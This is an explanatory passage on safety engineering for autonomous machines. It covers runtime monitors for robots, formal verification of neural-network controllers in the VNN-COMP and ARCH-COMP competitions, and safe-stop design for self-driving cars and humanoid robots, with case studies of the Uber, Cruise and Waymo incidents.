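The formula requires that, with probability 1, at some moment the radiation is critical (`rad = 2`) and the robot is in emergency mode (`sw = 2`). A robot that ignored the first critical reading and reacted to the second would satisfy this formula, while one that never met critical radiation would violate it despite doing nothing wrong. A formula that expresses the promise would have to begin "whenever the radiation is critical".

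A permanent halt is a questionable response. ASTM's standard for aircraft would not allow it, because it requires the monitor to be able to return control to the main controller. For a ground robot, there is a good argument for a stop that lasts until someone resets it, as a factory emergency stop does. But this robot halts where the radiation is worst and then ignores an operator who tries to steer it out, so a person may have to go in and get it. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the mode in one place as halting and in another as "immediate withdrawal". The proof shows that the robot never leaves the mode, which is correct if the mode is a halt but would be a serious fault if it is a withdrawal.

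Ignoring the operator's speed commands in caution mode is also questionable, because the robot keeps moving even if the operator requests zero speed. The model has separate signals for entering emergency mode and ending the mission, and an operator would need one of them to work as a stop.

### What needless stops cost

A monitor that often stops a robot for no good reason can lead operators to restart it out of habit, as Therac-25 operators did. ASTM's standard recommends that designers aim for an acceptable rate of false alarms and avoid chattering, which is rapid switching between the two controllers, but only its rules about delays and boundaries are mandatory.

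SOTER reduces chattering, the rapid switching between controllers, by returning control to the main controller only after the machine has moved into a smaller region well inside the safe one. A larger inner region returns control sooner but makes another switch to the backup more likely soon afterwards, while a smaller one keeps the slower, clumsier backup in control for longer.

In the Safe-ROS simulations, the monitor intervened so often that the team had to change the path planner's settings to keep its routes away from obstacles, and it still intervened several times after that. Benjumea and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the robot needs the monitor, but they do not count the interventions or estimate how many were unnecessary. The PRISM model of the radiation robot is better suited to that question because it can calculate the robot's expected time halted and its probability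 of completing the mission before anyone builds the robot.

A larger safety distance would also keep a robot out of narrow gaps. At 1 metre per second, the robot in the stopping-distance table would need a limit of 35 centimetres instead of 5. The Safe-ROS monitor uses the shortest distance in its scan, so walls beside the robot count as much as one in front. If the robot were 60 centimetres wide and the monitor measured from its sides, it could pass only through gaps wider than 130 centimetres, compared with 70 under the present rule.

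A monitor that checked only for obstacles ahead, and adjusted the limit to the robot's speed, would avoid most of those stops. But it would need the robot's speed and direction of travel. On this robot, an unverified program estimates both from the same laser scans, so the verified monitor would depend on that program.

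## Proving properties of neural-network controllers, 2017 to 2026

Engineers who design a monitor for a learned controller have to assume that the controller may send any command. A proof about the controller itself could justify a less conservative monitor. Since 2017 researchers have had tools that can sometimes produce such a proof.

Methods for verifying written code do not apply directly to neural networks. To check a stop routine, a verifier finds the branch that handles the stop command and reasons about what it does. A neural network has no such branch, only thousands or millions of numbers, mostly weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance". A network's learned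 behaviour, such as stopping for obstacles, depends on many weights together, and no line or variable corresponds to it.

A specification can therefore refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. The usual form is

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

Here N is the network, X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. For example, X could contain every distance below 1 metre, and Y could contain only the speed zero.

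### Two neurons by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a robot that is driving towards a wall. Its input x is the distance to the wall, from 0 to 4 metres. It has two neurons, a and b, and its output is a speed in metres per second:

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, x − 2)

speed = a − b

Each neuron calculates a sum and passes it on if it is positive. Otherwise the neuron is "off" and passes on 0. Engineers call this function a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A trained network would have less tidy numbers than these, but the method would be the same.

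It is easy to prove that the speed is 0 whenever the wall is at most 1 metre away, because neither sum is then positive and so both neurons are off.

A second property is that the speed never exceeds 1. The quickest way to check it is to calculate an interval for each neuron. For distances from 0 to 4 metres, a lies between 0 and 3 and b lies between 0 and 2, so the speed must lie between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound combines the value of a at 4 metres with a value that b has only at 2 metres or less, and the robot cannot be at both distances at once.

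An exact method considers every combination of neurons that are on and off.

| a | b | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 to 2 | x − 1, so at most 1 |
| on | on | 2 to 4 | (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1 |
| off | on | impossible | |

This proves the property, but each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle.

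Today's best tools work between these extremes. Instead of an interval, they bound each neuron by a straight line in x. Between 0 and 4 metres, a is never more than 0.75x, and b is never less than 0.75(x − 2). The speed is therefore at most

0.75x − 0.75(x − 2) = 1.5

The bound is half the previous one because x cancels out. It is still above 1, so the tool splits the region at 2 metres and tries again. Below 2 metres, b is off and a is at most 0.5x, so the speed is at most 1. Above 2 metres, both neurons are on and the speed is exactly 1. The proof therefore needs two cases instead of four, and the saving can be very large in a large network.

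### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

TCAS II, the collision-warning system whose requirements Heimdahl and Leveson analysed, is for aircraft with pilots. Engineers designed a newer system, ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. They first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement for the table, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

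In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of a prototype of these networks. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out bad advice for inputs that were not simulated.

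Like CBMC, one of the tools behind CERN's PLCverif, Reluplex combines the network with the opposite of the property and searches for values that satisfy both. It allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs to the same neuron. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

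General-purpose solvers did much worse. With four hours for each of eight simple questions, the well-known solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none, while Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds. The real properties took longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 h |
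| Similar encounter: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 11 h |
| Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 h |

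Reluplex also proved three further properties for one network each.

In the last row, the network's advice did not match the original table. Simulations had already suggested this, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row led to no change because the behaviour was acceptable and the property was stricter than necessary. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. As with the access-key and beam-mode checks at CERN, the tool found a mismatch and people had to decide which side was wrong.

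### What the tools can do in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP still uses the ACAS Xu networks. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, Vibecheck, proved the first property for all 45 networks in a total of about three minutes, whereas Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41 of them. Part of the speedup comes from running Vibecheck on a graphics processor.

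A two-person team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came second of 13 tools and gave no wrong answers.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the straight-line bounds and splitting described above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next with 79% and 78%. The competition grew from 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks a year later.

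| What the networks do | Parameters in each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Classify photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classify small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
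| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters was easier to verify than transformers with a thousandth as many, partly because some of the properties to be proved about it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also use functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound.

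The figure of 94% slightly overstates the field's capabilities. Almost a third of the instances come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. The participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that the organisers use as a baseline, solved 46%.

### Can the verdicts be trusted?

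Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN, the winner, gave one. Some benchmarks are designed to expose these errors. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Another hides counterexamples where ordinary searches tend to miss them, and α,β-CROWN gave its one bad answer on this benchmark.

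On other benchmarks, a false proof can go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed instances with counterexamples that a standard search could find, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT may have found a better method, but its ten bad answers on other benchmarks are a reason for doubt. A sensible long-term remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name, is to require proofs that a separate program can check. The Darlington team wanted the same kind of independent check on PVS.

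Even a correct proof may not describe the network on the robot. Most tools reason about real numbers, while computers round every result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again, because the format cannot hold so many digits. Therefore

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that numerical precision and the order of operations both affect the result. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the file formats for exchanging networks hide details such as number types and numerical optimisations, so certainty requires verifying the code that runs the network.

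The speed in the two-neuron network reaches exactly 1, so one upward rounding could push it over the limit. A proof that the speed stays below 0.99 would leave room for rounding, but someone would still have to show that the rounding errors on the chip that runs the network add up to less than 0.01.

VNN-COMP changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could reach opposite results on the same property and both be right under the rules. The organisers now run each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of a single program, and its input must meet the specification exactly. A result that meets the output condition only within 0.0001 earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, for inputs very close to the limit, the verdict still depends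 on how a computer runs the network.

The verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected the error if it grew too large. Katz and colleagues said that this increased confidence in the answer but did not guarantee that it was correct.

### Following the network and the machine together

A proof about one piece of advice does not show that following the advice prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. Answering it requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and a physical model of the machine together over time:

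1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds.
2. Calculate every command the network could give for those states.
3. Use the physical model to calculate every state the machine could reach before the next command.
4. Check those states against the safety limit, and repeat from step 2.

This is difficult because small errors accumulate. Suppose the robot with two neurons starts between 3.0 and 3.2 metres from the wall, receives a new speed every second, and adopts it immediately. Suppose also that the tool calculates the exact range of speeds at each step but does not record which speed belongs to which distance.

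| Time | True distances (m) | Distances according to the tool (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 to 3.2 | 3.0 to 3.2 |
| 1 s | 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| 2 s | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 3 s | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 4 s | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 7 s | 1.0 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

After two seconds, a robot at 1.2 metres drives at 0.2 metres per second and a robot at 1.0 metre stands still, so a second later both are at 1.0 metre. The tool also includes a robot at 1.0 metre driving at 0.2 metres per second, which never happens. It repeats this error every second until it warns of a collision by a robot that has already stopped. Practical tools avoid much of this error by storing the set of possible states in a form that preserves the connection between distance and speed. They can also divide the starting states into smaller boxes and follow each box separately.

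### A braking example

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for closed-loop analysis, includes a test case in which a car with neural-network cruise control follows another car. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the network's car is travelling at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind a car travelling at about 32 metres per second. The car in front then starts to brake. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and sets the car's acceleration ten times a second.

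The model has three variables for each car: position, speed v and acceleration A. Position changes at the rate v, and speed at the rate A. Acceleration follows the command c with a short lag and a little air resistance:

rate of change of A = −2A + 2c − 0.0001v²

For the car in front, c is −2. The property is that for 5 seconds the gap never falls below

10 + 1.4 × (speed of the network's car)

which is about 52 metres at the start. All four tools in the comparison proved this, in times from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

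The result does not show that the network has learned to brake, because a car that never braked would also pass. By the model's equations, the car in front covers about 139 metres in those 5 seconds, while a car behind it holding a steady 30.2 metres per second would cover 151. Starting from the smallest gap, 79 metres, the second car would still be 67 metres behind at the end, which is more than the required 52. Over 7 seconds, the gap would shrink to about 48 metres and that car would fail. The benchmark is suitable for comparing tools, but a manufacturer would need a longer window, preferably one that lasts until both cars have stopped.

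Some tools avoid fixed windows by verifying a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of states the machine can never leave, much like a monitor's set of recoverable states. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a second network, trained as the certificate, and combines it with the controller and the machine's equations. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The benchmark's machines have only two to six state variables.

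### Where closed-loop analysis struggles

The ARCH-COMP networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and tools can analyse many much larger networks in isolation. Even so, several of the 12 benchmarks are hard to verify. No tool has solved in full the benchmark in which one spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller behaves well in simulations, but the calculated set of possible states grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach, one of the tools, succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. A benchmark with a four-rotor drone took one tool 33 seconds and another almost an hour, and JuliaReach could not verify it for the full range of starting positions.

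Results also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system, such as how a pilot responds to a network's advice. In a benchmark on collision avoidance, an aircraft is sinking at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below. Networks advise the pilot once a second, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. Two tools prove that the aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for the first ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but they find a violation with the same networks if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

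Different timing assumptions can also lead tools to conflicting results. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a permitted range in time, and a fourth, immrax, found a case where it does not. Both results can be correct, because the first three tools modeled a network that issues a command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, while immrax modeled one that reacts continuously.

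### No formula for a pedestrian

In all these examples, the network receives numbers with a clear meaning, such as a distance or a speed, but a controller that uses a camera receives pixels. A car might be required to brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead, but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. This is why the car needs a neural network to recognise one. Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Researchers therefore prove other properties instead.

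The most common substitute is robustness to small disturbances. The verifier takes one photograph that the network classifies correctly, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and tries to prove that the classification stays the same. One network in the traffic-sign benchmark recognises 96% of German test signs, but no tool proved robustness in any of the benchmark's 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

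When such a proof succeeds, it covers one photograph and its near copies. It does not cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left, because that shift changes many pixels by large amounts. A benchmark for indoor robots is more realistic because it moves the camera instead of altering pixels at random. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot driving at half a metre per second covers in 20 millionths of a second.

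A more ambitious substitute is a model of the camera. Researchers train a second network, a generator, to produce realistic images from a few meaningful numbers. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as a single network with four inputs, so researchers can state properties in terms of the aircraft's position. Nine tools solved all 60 instances in the benchmark.

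In a similar benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools solved 20 of 21 instances, but 12 of those answers were counterexamples, cases where the estimate was further off than the specification allowed.

This approach yields a useful proof as long as the generator's images resemble the camera's. In the four-variable model from Darlington, the generator takes the place of IN, the function that describes how sensors turn the world into inputs. If the generator never produces an image of a wet taxiway in low sun, the proof does not cover that case. Nobody can prove that a generator covers every image a real camera might deliver, so this part of the argument relies on tests.

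### Contracts, samples and training

One way to limit the problem is a perception contract, a statement of how far the perceived value may differ from the true one. Suppose the two-neuron robot estimates its distance with a camera, and the contract says that the estimate is never more than 0.3 metres too high. Then the robot never gets closer to the wall than 0.7 metres, if it starts further away than that. The proof is a short induction on the true distance x at each command:

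- If the estimate is 1 or less, the robot stands still.
- If the estimate is between 1 and 2, the speed is the estimate minus 1, which is at most x − 0.7. After one second, at least 0.7 metres remain.
- If the estimate is 2 or more, the speed is 1. The true distance is at least 1.7, so again at least 0.7 metres remain.

The proof does not model pixels. It puts all the uncertainty about the camera into one contract, which engineers can test and a runtime monitor with a second sensor could check while the robot drives. Someone still has to show that the contract holds. This form of contract suits small errors in the estimate, but a wall that the camera fails to notice breaks it completely.

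Statistics can support such a contract where proof is infeasible. Two tools in VNN-COMP, NNV and its successor n2v, offer a method called conformal prediction. In the simplest version, an engineer measures the error on 999 random samples and records the largest. The chance that the next sample from the same source has a larger error is at most 1 in 1,000. The method works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. However, if a camera takes ten pictures a second, the error could exceed the bound once every 100 seconds on average, and the calculation no longer applies if the robot moves to a building that the samples did not cover.

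Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. ARCH-COMP tests this with a robot that has to drive around an obstacle. The two controllers are the same size, but the first was trained on single points and the second on whole sets of nearby states. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. For small controllers, such training is probably the easiest improvement available.

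For networks that classify images, the same idea costs a lot of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose training aimed at provable robustness, on a standard set of small photographs with ten classes:

| Permitted change per pixel | Correct answers | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of the full range | 84% | 66% |
| 8/255 of the full range | 57% | 35% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. A network that is right 57% of the time would not reliably detect whether a person is standing in front of a robot, no matter how many of its answers come with a proof.

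## Vehicles and legged robots that cannot simply stop, 2018 to 2026

For machines that cannot simply stop, defining the safe state is often the hardest part of the specification. A robot arm can brake and stand still, but a car that halts in the fast lane may cause another crash, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Even if a neural network recognised every pedestrian, someone would still have to decide what the car should do next.

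### Minimal risk conditions

Engineers call a self-driving car's equivalent of a safe state a minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016 standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The standard does not prescribe where to stop. Depending on the fault and the traffic, the car may stop in its lane, leave the flow of traffic or return to its depot. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must do this without human help.

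Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must switch on its hazard lights and slow to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 110 metres to stop, and it may come to rest in a live lane.

California's 2026 rules add a command that a car cannot obey by stopping. Emergency officials can direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Cars already inside the area must drive out, Sierra Daily News reports. A car that has pulled over there because of a faulty sensor is in a minimal risk condition, but it is not allowed to stay. Both rules are reasonable, so the car's designers have to decide which takes priority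 and when the car has to be towed.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's sensors and computers, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in emergencies. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

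The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay put or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

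Only 1.2 seconds before the impact did the software establish that she was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. Uber had specified what should happen then:

1. If preventing a collision requires braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the situation is an emergency.
2. For one second, the software does not brake. It checks that the hazard is real and looks for another path, while the operator has a chance to take over. No alarm sounds.
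3. If the hazard remains and braking within those two limits can still prevent the collision, the car brakes as hard as they allow.
4. If not, the car sounds an alarm and slows down gradually.

The software did as specified, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit a woman at 39 mph.

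The one-second delay is the most striking part of this design, but the braking limits mattered at least as much. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under the second limit, the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, which was longer than the time left. The NTSB's figures allow a rough comparison:

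| Response, starting 1.2 seconds before the impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| Full braking, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to act | about 14 mph |

The last row assumes the car braked at 0.92 g, the rate the police calculated it could achieve on that road. Braking would also have given the woman slightly more time to get out of the way.

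Uber wanted to avoid braking hard for hazards that did not exist, which was a legitimate concern because a car that does so may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed needless braking. But this concern cannot justify step 4, because by then the software has had a second to check the hazard, and braking hard makes an unavoidable collision less severe. Unlike the delivery robot's unhandled stop command, this case had a specified response, but it was the wrong one. Uber later changed the response so that the car also applies the maximum permitted braking to make a crash less severe.

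The design also assumed that the operator was watching the road. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. The company had cameras that could have revealed this, but it rarely reviewed operators' behaviour.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

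### A Cruise car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her forward as it tried to pull over.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to either pull over or stay where it was after a collision, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In this case, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

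Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But this car had already come to a stable stop, and it moved again because of a wrong inference about the impact. A safer rule would keep the car stationary after it hits a person until someone had established where that person was. The car would then block a lane, sometimes unnecessarily.

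Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test drives are unlikely to reveal something so rare. A table of possible collisions might have exposed the fault earlier if one column had recorded whether the person was in front of the car, beside it, under it or in an unknown position, because someone would have had to choose a response for "unknown".

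The recall covered all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary if it had been running the updated version. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also opened an investigation, which covered another pedestrian crash and two reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo's NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers the first two rounds of incidents in the table below. Its November filing, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, covers the others.

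| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
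| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped all freeway rides after California banned them |

The June recall gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, which is a perception failure. It also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a fault in the rules. With the second fault, a car might detect both a row of cones and a slow truck, then drive between the cones to avoid the truck.

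In response, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Slowing down is useful because it does not depend on certain detection. The October incidents show that these changes were not enough.

On 10 November, police on a California freeway were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car tried to pass anyway and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Drivers have to infer the command to stay back from the way the patrol car is moving, because there is no sign or traffic light.

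California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the incursions into construction zones. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

### When the officer disappears from view

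Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

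Waymo's actual software is far more complicated, but two one-line rules show how such a fault can arise. In the first, the car waits only while it can see the signal to stop:

`hold = sees_stop_signal`

If a van passes between the car and the officer, `sees_stop_signal` becomes false and the car may drive. The second rule remembers the command:

`hold_next = (hold or sees_stop_signal) and not sees_go_signal`

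Now the car waits until the officer waves it on, just as a factory emergency stop lasts until someone resets it. If the officer leaves without waving, the car never moves again, so it needs a fallback, such as asking a remote operator after a minute. The designer must also decide who may signal the car to go. Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light.

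Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is a reason for caution about such fixes. It covers Waymo cars that improperly passed stopped school buses. The report lists 12 citations between September and November 2025 and a software update that Waymo finished installing on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

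Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had, Fortune reported in November. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. These figures do not include the closed-lane incidents, which caused no collisions or injuries. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still fail to reliably obey cones or police officers, which is what matters most to road workers.

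### What happens when a humanoid loses power

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its software keeps correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power and the knees give way, the hips can fall half a metre in about a third of a second. Brakes in the joints would lock the robot's pose, but it would stay up only if it was already balanced and almost still.

A simple model shows why a walking robot cannot stop at any moment. It treats the robot as a single weight at height h above the ground, supported by legs that weigh nothing. If the weight is moving forward at speed v, the robot can bring it to rest by pushing on the ground at a point that lies ahead of the weight by

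v√(h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a weight 0.9 metres above the ground, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot therefore has to push on the ground 30 centimetres ahead of its weight. If its feet reach only 10 centimetres ahead, it can stop without another step only at speeds below about 0.33 metres per second.

At higher speeds the robot has to finish its stride, which takes power, working sensors and a clear patch of floor. A stop command that cuts the power mid-stride prevents the robot from finishing. In runtime monitoring terms, the robot's state is recoverable only while its controller is running.

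Designers can choose among several responses:

| Response | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | nothing | the robot falls, along with anything it is carrying |
| Lock the joints, then cut the power | joint brakes and a balanced posture | the robot topples if it is moving or someone pushes it |
| Stand still with the power on | working motors, sensors and balance software | any failure becomes a fall |
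| Sit or kneel, then cut the power | the same, plus time and free floor | the robot is too slow, or comes down on someone |
| Keep people at a distance | a fence or reliable detection | someone gets inside the distance |

Standing still with the power on is a category 2 stop, so it cannot serve as an emergency stop. Sitting down and then cutting the power fits category 1. This is the best of these responses for a working robot, because the robot can stay seated without power. But it depends on the controller, which may be what has failed. Cutting the power immediately must therefore remain available as a last resort, and people need to be far enough away that the robot won't hit them if it falls. A robot 1.75 metres tall can hit someone about that far away, or further if its arms are stretched out.

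ISO has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025, when humanoid robots were already in use in warehouses.

### A robot that kneels when someone approaches

In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and avoids them, stops or sits down in response. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

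Kneeling early is a good idea because the robot then has only a short way to fall when someone reaches it, but it requires detecting people from some way off. If kneeling takes 2 seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time. To be down before the person comes within 1.75 metres, the robot has to start kneeling when they are about 5 metres apart. At a blind corner, it may not see anyone until they are much closer.

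The robot detects people with vision-based sensors and an onboard AI chip, so only tests can show that it detects them. A promotional video shows that the manoeuvre is possible, but not how often the robot fails to detect someone.

### An exit for every phase of a task

Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds, or about 23 kilograms. If it kneels while it is holding a box that heavy, it also has to do something with the box. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, because stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own. For a humanoid that puts boxes on a shelf, the exits might look like this:

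| Phase | Exit when an operator withdraws permission |
|---|---|
| Walking with empty hands | finish the step, then sit |
| Lifting a box | lower the box, then sit |
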